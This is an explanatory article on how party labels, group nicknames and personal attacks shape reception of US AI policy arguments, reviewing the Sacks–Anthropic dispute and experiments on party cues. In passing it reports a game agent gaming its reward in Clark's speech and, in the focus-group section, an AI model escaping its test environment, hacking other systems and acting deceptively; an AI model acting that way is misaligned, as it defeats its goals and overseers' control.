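# Partisan labels, personal attacks and selective reading in the AI policy debate

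## What are partisan and personal framings, and how did AI policy arguments come to carry them?

A partisan or personal framing is information about the people behind a policy argument that reaches an audience with the argument. It may be the name of the party that supports a bill, a nickname for the camp that wants it, or an accusation against the person who wrote it. Such framings have become common in US arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), including those over whether developers must test their systems for safety and whether states may pass their own AI laws. Political scientists and psychologists have studied such framings for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their work bears on whether a label or an attack changes who listens to an argument and who believes it. Philosophers have asked whether readers should avoid sources that look biased or weigh what they say anyway.

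### One law, shown four ways

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require developers to test AI models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were pursuing a similar plan to make companies test for such risks and report them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

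A reader might meet the law in any of these made-up headlines:

- Bare: "Bill would require safety tests before release of AI models."
- With a party endorser: "Republican senator backs bill to require safety tests for AI models."
- With a group label: "Doomers push bill to require safety tests", or from the other side, "Accelerationists fight bill to require safety tests."
- With an attack on its author: "AI boss who would profit from hobbling small rivals wants safety tests."

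The developer's obligations are the same in all four. The party endorsement is a partisan cue, meaning information about which party or partisan figure supports or opposes a proposal. A reporter can make the plan look Republican by naming only Thune, or Democratic by naming only Klobuchar, without writing anything false.

Source cues are broader and include any information about who makes an argument, such as their party, employer, funder or expertise. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" are loaded source cues. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible, and that some of them use the word for themselves. Group labels can become partisan cues once the public connects the group with a party.

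Partisan labels can also be crude. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts six camps in American AI politics and objects to a campaign-finance tracker that sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" category includes a network funded largely by Anthropic, whose backers fear catastrophe from advanced AI. It also includes groups that receive money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who think the problem is who controls the technology.

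A personal attack, or ad hominem, is a criticism of the person or group making an argument, offered as a reason to reject the argument. "Anthropic paid for this advertisement" is a source cue, but it becomes a personal attack if the speaker adds "so ignore it."

### The four steps of engagement

Whether a framing "works" is several questions, because engaging with an argument involves four separable steps. A person chooses to open the message, pays attention to it, thinks about the reasons in it, and accepts or rejects it. The same framing can help with some of these steps and hinder others.

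An endorsement from the reader's own party may make them more likely to accept an argument and less likely to think about it, since a reader who trusts the party can skip the reasons. An endorsement from the rival party could do the reverse, prompting the reader to search the argument for flaws. An attack on the author adds conflict, which may attract people who would never open an article about testing rules, but it also gives them a reason to dismiss what they read.

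Suppose 1,000 people see the headline without the attack, 50 open the article, and 20 of them come out in favor of the law. With the attack in the headline, 100 open the article and 25 come out in favor. The attack has lowered the acceptance rate among readers from 40% to 25%, but the law has gained five supporters. If only 15 of the 100 had come out in favor, it would have lost five. These totals leave out the 900 people who saw the attack in the headline but didn't open the article, some of whom will have made up their minds from the headline alone.

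An experiment that gives every participant the full text can measure how they think about it and whether they accept it, but not how the framing affects whether people choose to open it. Click counts measure that choice, but not how people think about the text afterward or whether they accept it.

### Kinds of personal attack

The AI debate has supplied specimens of every common kind, from all sides.

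Attacks on character accuse someone of dishonesty or some other vice. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the charge that an Anthropic cofounder told "a straightforward lie" about the company's severance agreements. The cofounder had described the terms as ambiguous, while former employees said the gag clauses were explicit. Nolan (2025) recalls in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei once likened President Donald Trump to a "feudal warlord".

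Weiss-Blatt (2026) attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky's competence in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, complaining that a documentary put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky did write one, but he has also written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades.

A charge of financial interest is a claim that the speaker stands to gain if the audience believes the argument. The best-known example in AI policy is the accusation of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

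A charge of group bias attributes an argument to the speaker's side. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued in October 2025 that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence, Nolan reported. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes another such charge, that Anthropic makes "woke AI".

Both camps often accuse others of hypocrisy. According to Basu, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's "AI czar", has told laboratories that ask for a slower pace to slow themselves down. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime advocate of stopping the race, makes a related complaint from the other camp. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted as So8res (2026), he writes that company leaders admit a sizable chance of disaster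 and excuse themselves by promising to race more safely than others.

The last framing is guilt by association. Critics of the AI safety movement often mention that its donors included Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud. The donations were real, but his fraud has nothing to do with whether an AI model is dangerous.

Some of these accusations are relevant evidence. If an executive misdescribed a contract, readers have some reason to be careful with that executive's next unverified statement about safety. Yudkowsky's fan fiction gives them no reason to be more careful with his statements. The type of attack does not determine whether it is relevant, since a charge of financial interest can be well founded in one case and empty in another.

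### Sacks, Clark and "regulatory capture"

People in the AI debate were attacking each other's motives well before the White House joined in, while state legislators of both parties were still passing AI bills together. An article in Salon (2024) charged that the people warning loudest of extinction had helped to found and fund the leading AI companies. The debate changed in October 2025, when a senior official made such a charge against a named company and the company answered.

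The occasion was a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only a pile of clothes, but Clark says humanity is looking at real creatures, AI systems that nobody fully understands. One reason Clark gives for being "deeply afraid" is a 2016 program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove its boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because that earned more points. Clark thinks it is still hard to specify goals for today's far more capable systems. Another reason is that these systems have begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

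The policy request at the end of the speech is mild. Clark wants companies to listen to the public, and wants the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving AI systems. But the speech contains a personal framing, a remark that some people are "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

Sacks, then still in office, replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The post makes one claim about Anthropic's motive and one about its effects, but doesn't discuss the boat or AI systems that help to build other AI systems.

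The underlying dispute was over a California law, Senate Bill 53, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. Clark said the company would have preferred one federal standard but backed the state bill because Congress had not produced one.

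Amodei's longer answer came on October 21. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, makes these points against the charge:

- SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption.
- Startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.
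- Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and so had almost the entire Senate, which struck the ban down by 99 votes to 1.

The exemption is the best of these. If SB 53 puts duties only on companies of that size, it can hardly be what is damaging startups. The exemption is weaker evidence against the claim about motive, because a large company might also like a rule that it already follows and its large competitors do not.

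Amodei writes that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", yet much of his statement consists of partisan cues. He agrees with Vice President JD Vance, praises Trump's AI Action Plan, sides with two Republican senators on chip exports to China, and cites a conservative think tank's finding that Anthropic's model was less politically biased than most. Amodei had drawn a partisan attack, and he evidently judged that reasons alone would not be enough for the audience in Washington.

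Others joined in, and the argument moved further from the law. By Nolan's account, Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Hoffman answered that Sacks had not read the post. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic, Nolan reports, pointing out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use.

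In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), a technology editor with long experience of corporate spin, doubted the charge of bad faith and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's reading of two people, though even some harsh critics share it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway.

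### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the "hoax"

In November 2025 Sacks extended his criticism from one company to a movement, arguing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it had produced the public distrust of AI in the United States. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes the charge and traces it to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the scholar of technology culture who criticized the documentary above.

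Weiss-Blatt had been tracking the funding for years. By an earlier count, in Techdirt's *2023*, effective altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars on "AI existential risk" since 2014. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its members came to rank AI among the most serious dangers. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 2025 Weiss-Blatt's total had passed $1 billion, and the map of recipients included hundreds of groups. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots.

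Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and sees enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made it look. Adelstein added that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

The research supports the claim that a few donors paid for a large share of the organizations that warn of AI catastrophe, but not Sacks's further claim that their money made Americans distrust AI. For that, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, and 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's spending. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 count also left out money for nearer concerns such as jobs, fairness and privacy. Adelstein says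 that these everyday harms, along with cheating, are what most people worry about. If so, the public's fears and the donors' grants are largely about different things, although years of talk about extinction may have made people more negative about AI in general.

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and another large donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April.

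Trump took up the theme in September 2026. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Two days later Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, which pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. That question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that the same leaders want regulation because it would make them richer.

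Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how Trump grouped AI risk with the Russia investigation, climate change and the impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Days earlier, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. People who knew nothing about AI could now work out which side to take from where they stood on older political disputes.

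Not all politicians followed the list. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning was convincing and that development must slow down. Republican Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", as Basu noted.

### Charges against the industry and its allies

People who favor regulation have attacked their opponents' motives just as readily, and they too usually point to money. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while shaping federal AI policy. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by April 2026 Sacks had left his post as czar and launched an AI super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

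The larger target was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes most state regulation of AI and had campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law. Gage lists its main donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave another $25 million. After the 2026 midterm elections, a rival group, Guardrails Alliance, said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic." The group was using financial-interest attack and guilt by association, encouraging voters to reject a candidate because of who paid for the advertisements, whatever the candidate thinks about testing rules.

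The same attack could be made against the other side's candidates. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network that backs safety legislation. In all, Gage counts $27.9 million in election spending by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by super PACs that favor regulation.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics of the company published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say it warns of AI that improves itself beyond human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakened its own pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

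In the scheme above, this is mainly a charge of hypocrisy, combined with charges about financial interest and character. Unlike most such charges, it included specific claims. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, Constantin reports. In February 2026 the company had also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more powerful models. The center also said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A reader can check these claims against filings, policy texts and lobbying records. The phrase about a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" is an inference about motive, which can't be checked this way.

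The Center for AI Safety's complaint about self-serving regulation sounds like the one Sacks made thirteen months before, but Sacks blamed Anthropic for too much state regulation, while the Center blames it for watering regulation down. Anthropic may have done some of each, on different bills. Still, two sets of critics attributed contrary behavior to the same motive, which suggests that the motive is easy to allege whatever the company does.

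The signatories don't all fit under one of the usual labels. Soares and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, both signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, promoted this range of views, saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The list is a source cue in the signatories' favor, but parts of it deserve more weight than others. Agreement between Tegmark and Verdon is informative because it is surprising. The Fields Medals that several signatories hold deserve less weight, because the highest honor in mathematics gives them no special knowledge of a company's lobbying.

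Anthropic's public response was general. A spokesperson quoted in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". A year earlier, the White House had treated Anthropic and the safety movement as a single lobby.

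## Does a party label or a known messenger change how a policy argument is received?

Party labels can change people's opinion of a policy more than the policy's contents do. Geoffrey Cohen's classic *Party Over Policy* (2003) showed this in four experiments on welfare with American college students. A much larger study of real news articles has since found weaker effects, and there is little evidence on AI.

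### Cohen's welfare experiments

In the first experiment, Cohen gave strongly partisan students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, came with almost none of the extras and ended after 18 months. No real American program was more generous than the first version or harsher than the second.

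Cohen also varied the politics. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse. Each report quoted a politician from each party. The 72 students whose answers Cohen kept rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), with these averages:

| Students and plan | Democrats favor it | Republicans favor it |
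|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, harsh plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, harsh plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh welfare plan backed by Democrats far better than a generous one backed by Republicans. Conservatives gave their highest rating to a generous plan backed by Republicans.

Cohen had not predicted that plans would do better when they went against their supporters' reputation. The effect was clear for Republican backing but only marginal for Democratic backing. One explanation Cohen suggested is that people trust a source more when it argues against its usual bias. If that carries over to AI, a Republican endorsement should raise support for mandatory safety tests more than it raises support for deregulation.

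The students had paid some attention to the contents. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label rated the generous plan 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. When the labels said that Democrats backed the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one, students preferred the harsh plan, rating it 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed the party as closely as the rest.

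Hardly any of the students thought the party label had swayed them. In all four experiments they said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government had shaped their opinion most. In the last experiment, liberals rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.4 out of 7 on themselves, 5.2 on other Democrats and 5.6 on Republicans. Asking people whether a label swayed them is therefore a poor way to measure its effect.

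### Shortcut or loyalty?

Results like these have two standard explanations. People who lack the time or knowledge to judge a welfare plan may use the label as a shortcut, trusting their party to have judged the plan for them. Or the label may trigger group loyalty, so that people look for reasons to agree with their own side. The second is a form of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that protects a conclusion or group loyalty one already has.

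If people use a party label as a shortcut, they should read the argument less carefully and rely on the label less once they learn the policy's details. A loyal partisan could read every word and still adopt the party's position.

Cohen looked for signs of the shortcut in a third experiment, where 28 conservative students compared the two plans side by side. Those who saw party labels said they had read slightly more closely than those who saw none (6.29 against 5.85 out of 7). They listed slightly fewer thoughts (6.5 against 7.5) and recalled about as many details (9.8 against 10.1). None of these differences was statistically significant, yet the labels reversed which plan the students preferred.

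This is weak evidence against the shortcut. With 28 people, only a large drop in attention would have shown up. Cohen also told the students to expect a memory test, so they had a reason to read closely that someone scrolling past a headline doesn't have.

In the fourth experiment, Cohen described a job-training program to 49 liberal students and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. The students then wrote editorials about the program, believing that policy makers would see them. Of those told about the opposition, 71% argued against the program, while 76% of the others argued for it. The two groups also described the program differently, although they had read the same description. In the group that knew of Democratic opposition, 54% portrayed it as mostly stringent, with phrases such as "menial labor", compared with 16% of the others. Cohen concludes that a party's position changes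 what its supporters think the policy is.

Party loyalty could explain that result, but so could a reasonable inference. A liberal who hears that Democrats oppose a job-training program may suspect that the article left out a drawback. Some students read a version with hard evidence that the program worked, and they rated its arguments as equally strong whether or not Democrats opposed the program. Democratic opposition still turned them against it, which favors the loyalty explanation.

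Policy messages persuaded people about as well when their own party's leader disagreed, according to Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. This is evidence against the idea that loyalty distorts how people weigh reasons. The researchers tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some participants where Donald Trump or Joe Biden stood. The leader's position also shifted opinions. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, says people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the results.

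This is better evidence about loyalty than Cohen's, because it covers many issues and a much wider public. But participants learned only where the leaders stood, without the talking points that partisan media usually add, so real party messages might do more to reduce the effect of an opposing argument.

Two large experiments with American adults, summarized in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, give some support to the shortcut explanation. Giving people facts about a policy weakened the influence of party labels, while getting them to think harder did not do so by itself. People seem to rely on labels partly because they lack information. But Cohen's students had plenty of information and still followed the label, so information evidently doesn't always outweigh a label, at least one as strong as "95% of House Democrats".

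Neither party's supporters look especially prone to any of this. One preprint's title is its finding: *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*.

### Labels in real news

Most experiments on party labels use short, invented texts with blunt labels. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) instead sampled 70 news articles about political proposals and made two versions of each, one with the party cues and one without. Skytte showed them to representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans and found that the cues had mostly modest effects on what people thought of the proposals. An earlier plan for this kind of study, *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News*, used Associated Press articles and masked the cues by careful editing.

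According to Skytte, invented texts may produce larger effects because real articles often contain more information about the policy and their party cues are subtler and more ambiguous. A report on AI testing might mention a Republican senator in the fourth paragraph, an industry group's objection in the fifth and a Democrat with a similar plan in the sixth, so readers would have to work out which side is their own party's.

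A third reason may be that many people already know where their party stands on a familiar issue, which they can't know for an invented policy. For example, many readers already associate a border wall with Republicans, so adding the party label to an article about one would change little, even if the party shaped their opinions years ago. Modest effects from one article are therefore compatible with parties having a large influence over time.

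Public knowledge of where the parties stand on AI policy falls somewhere between the invented welfare plan and the border wall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, and 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any policy area. If many people still don't know which party favors what, a label on an AI bill would give them new information and could have more effect than a label on an immigration bill. Skytte's other point suggests a smaller effect, since a real article about an AI bill would also explain what the bill does.

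Even a large effect from party labels would not show that partisanship has made people unreasonable, as Coppock (2025) argues in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, a critical review of the book *The Power of Partisanship*. The book uses label experiments to support claims about how growing partisan hostility affects politics and everyday life. Coppock reanalyzed the experiments and found that a party's support for a policy raises support among its own followers and lowers it among the other party's. He accepts those estimates but denies that they support the book's main argument.

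An experiment that adds a party label or a known messenger to a policy argument changes the information people get about the policy, while their partisanship stays the same. A mild Republican who usually agrees with Senator Thune has a good reason to think better of a testing bill after learning that Thune backs it, even without disliking Democrats. To measure the effect of partisanship, researchers would have to make some people more partisan than others and compare them.

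Labels from the other side can also shift people's views. *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences* (Sevenans and van Erkel, 2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which people learned that a party they disliked supported a policy. Part of the effect was indirect, as people revised their guess about where their own party stood, sometimes wrongly, and changed their own position to match. In the American case, a Republican who reads about Senator Klobuchar's testing plan but not about Thune's might assume that Republican senators oppose the idea.

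A report that names both senators would prevent that mistake. It might also make people more open to the other side. *Updating amidst Disagreement* found that partisans who know their own party's position also take the opposing party's position into account, at least when they rate a policy on a scale.

### Unfavorable labels and the search for information

All of these experiments gave people the text to read. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, also measured whether a party label made people want to know more. In March 2023 they told 964 volunteers that the United States had finished negotiating a free trade agreement with the United Kingdom and that Congress would vote on it. One-seventh read nothing about the parties' positions. The rest read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans, or most members of both parties either supported or opposed the agreement.

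Favorable labels did nothing measurable. Unfavorable ones cut support:

- Opposition from the volunteer's own party lowered the share in favor by about 20 percentage points (Ma and Miles give 22 in one place and 19 in another).
- Opposition from both parties lowered it by 15 points.
- Support from the rival party lowered it by 10 to 13 points.

The lopsided result may be partly due to high initial support. About 80% of the whole sample favored the agreement, so favorable labels had little room to raise support. However, Ma and Miles found the same pattern when they asked whether the agreement would benefit the volunteer, the local community or the country, where the starting levels were lower.

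At the end of the survey, Ma and Miles told the volunteers they could leave or stay to read about an American trade agreement. The choices included articles from Reuters, The New York Times and Fox News, and statements from business leaders, unions and economists. Half of the volunteers clicked on something. Those who had learned that their own party opposed the agreement were 11 percentage points more likely to do so than those who had seen no label, and those who had learned that the rival party supported it were 9 points more likely.

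So an unfavorable label can lower acceptance and raise interest at the same time. If people had used the label only to save effort, it would have lowered their interest. Ma and Miles think the labels made people anxious about who would lose from trade, which led them to look for information. They concede that surprise could also explain the searching, since a Democrat who expects the party to favor trade may want to know why it doesn't. Anxiety also doesn't easily explain why Ma and Miles report more searching only for the two partisan labels, since opposition from both parties should worry people too, and it did reduce support.

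The lesson for AI policy is limited. The reading material was about a 2012 agreement with South Korea, so the clicks show curiosity about trade deals in general, not a wish to read the case for the one at issue. The volunteers had already finished the survey and had nothing else competing for their attention. They were also an unusual group, since 65% had college degrees and 64% were men.

The effects may also be specific to trade. In a second survey, with 974 volunteers, Ma and Miles attached party labels to a trade agreement with Japan, an income tax cut and a bill to loosen rules on hiring teenagers. The labels significantly changed opinions only of the trade agreement. Ma and Miles argue that people can tell whether a tax cut will benefit them, and have moral views about teenage labor, but can't easily predict how a trade agreement will affect them. By that reasoning, party labels should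 change opinions of a bill on testing AI models, as they did for the trade agreement, because few people can tell how such a bill would affect their job or their safety.

### Messengers and names in the AI debate

The studies of AI messages mostly vary the executive who issues a warning, the scientist who explains it or the name of the movement behind it, rather than a party label.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of a famous messenger with other evidence. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reaction to a message. In July 2026 Engagious played a message in favor of AI safety rules to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. To make catastrophic risk plausible, the message cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman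 of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, all of whom run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious cut the three executives and described a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively, in a case involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on people of both ideologies, who had earlier regarded such dangers as conjecture.

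The focus groups can't establish whether conservatives distrust AI executives or whether events persuade better than people do. Nobody heard the same warning without the names, so conservatives may have rejected the warning itself rather than the executives. The August script also differed in other ways. It replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Engagious also doesn't report dial scores or group sizes, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the versions they heard.

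Participants in July supported the six proposed rules, including government testing and a way to turn off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the messengers look less important for policy, because conservatives wanted the rules even though the executives failed to convince them of a danger.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a randomized experiment that varied who delivered a message about AI. Most of the 2,142 American participants were given a short text about AI and the environment from either a scientist or a journalist, and the rest served as a control group. The text was either positive, about saving energy, or negative, about AI's high electricity use. Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

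Positive texts raised the rating by 20.4 points when they came from a scientist and by 20.7 when they came from a journalist. Negative texts lowered it by 28.4 points when they came from a scientist and by 30.4 when they came from a journalist. The rating therefore differed by about 50 points between positive and negative texts, but by at most two between the two sources. Negative texts also raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a similar scale.

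The messenger made a significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes. A positive text made people want an AI-enabled fridge slightly more when it came from a scientist than when it came from a journalist. With so many outcomes, one difference could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that it makes little difference whether a scientist or a journalist explains AI's energy use. They are weaker evidence about partisan messengers, because neither source had an obvious side and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. A text from Sacks or Amodei would be a much harder test of the claim that the messenger matters little.

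In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism, about 1,200 British adults rated the names of several movements and causes, each shown with a short description. "AI safety", "pandemic preparedness" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" rated highest, with "effective altruism" slightly behind. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, came last by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would prefer even the next least popular item to it. "Longtermism" also did worst in the organization's survey of about 2,100 Americans, whether they saw the term, the description or both.

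The British survey also asked which topic people would most like to learn more about, which is closer to choosing to open an article. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" and "AI safety" led again, and "longtermism" was last again. But "pandemic preparedness", which people liked, did poorly, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about it during Covid-19.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a name, because the names stand for different ideas. People who dislike "longtermism" may dislike giving priority to the distant future, and in the American survey they disliked the description even without the word. Rethink Priorities calls the surveys pilots and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. To learn whether "effective altruism" harms an argument for testing AI models, researchers would have to show people the same argument with and without the name.

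A survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against blocking state AI laws, looks at first like the test of famous messengers that Engagious did not run. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked voters about statements by five public figures:

| Speaker | Statement, in short | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
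| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks | Government must cut red tape so US companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names to avoid biasing the answers, so the survey measured only the appeal of the statements. The institute's shorter summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, names the pope, Hawley and Andreessen without mentioning that voters didn't see their names. A reader could easily conclude that voters trust the pope on AI more than they trust a venture capitalist. That may well be true, but the survey didn't test it. The statements also make very different claims, and it is easier to agree that engineers should have moral discernment than that AI may be the best thing civilization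 has ever created.

The design could test the effect of messengers if a random half of the voters saw the speakers' names. The difference between the two halves' responses would show how much each name helps or hurts an argument.

Toscano and Stone did randomize party in another part of the survey, but they attached it to a candidate rather than an argument. They asked people whether a position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district. Each person saw one party and one of three positions: support for holding AI companies liable for harm to children, for limiting state AI laws, or for faster permits for power plants that supply data centers.

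Both Trump voters and Harris voters favored candidates who would hold companies liable. In the 17 states where Trump did best, both groups reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. A Republican label evidently did not make that position acceptable to Republican voters there. Voters in the other states did not react badly to such candidates. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching their vote "with a grain of salt". The answers are also about candidates, and a voter might accept an argument for federal limits on state AI laws and still prefer someone else for Congress.

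### The missing experiment

None of these studies attaches different party labels to the same AI policy text and then measures whether people choose to read it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is similar in that it varies whether a government or private firms developed a proposed AI regulation, but it uses no party labels and measures support for the proposal rather than whether people choose to read it.

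The missing experiment would use one short news report on a bill to require safety tests before an AI model is released. Researchers would vary only the endorsement in the headline and text: Republican senators, Democratic senators, both or neither. They could use any of these labels truthfully by drawing on Thune's and Klobuchar's plans.

Participants would see a page with half a dozen headlines on different subjects and could open any of them or none. The researchers would record who opens the AI report and how long they spend on it. Afterward they would ask everyone about the bill, whether or not they had opened the report.

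Comparing only the people who chose to read the report can be misleading, because the label may affect who reads it. Suppose a Democratic label drives away all but the most curious Republicans. Those who remain may like the bill more than Republicans who read the unlabeled report, even if the label made each of them more skeptical. The researchers could therefore require a separate, randomly assigned group to read the report. They could measure the label's effect on judgment in that group and its effect on readership in the group that was free to choose. They could also ask participants to list their thoughts, as Cohen did, to see whether the label changed what they looked for in the text.

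The experiment would have to be large. If 20% of people open the unlabeled report and a label raises this to 25%, researchers need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Democrats and Republicans will probably react in opposite directions, so each of the four versions needs a separate group for each party. That makes eight groups, or about 8,800 people, not counting those who must read the report. This is fewer than in Skytte's sample, but about forty times the number of students in Cohen's four main experiments.

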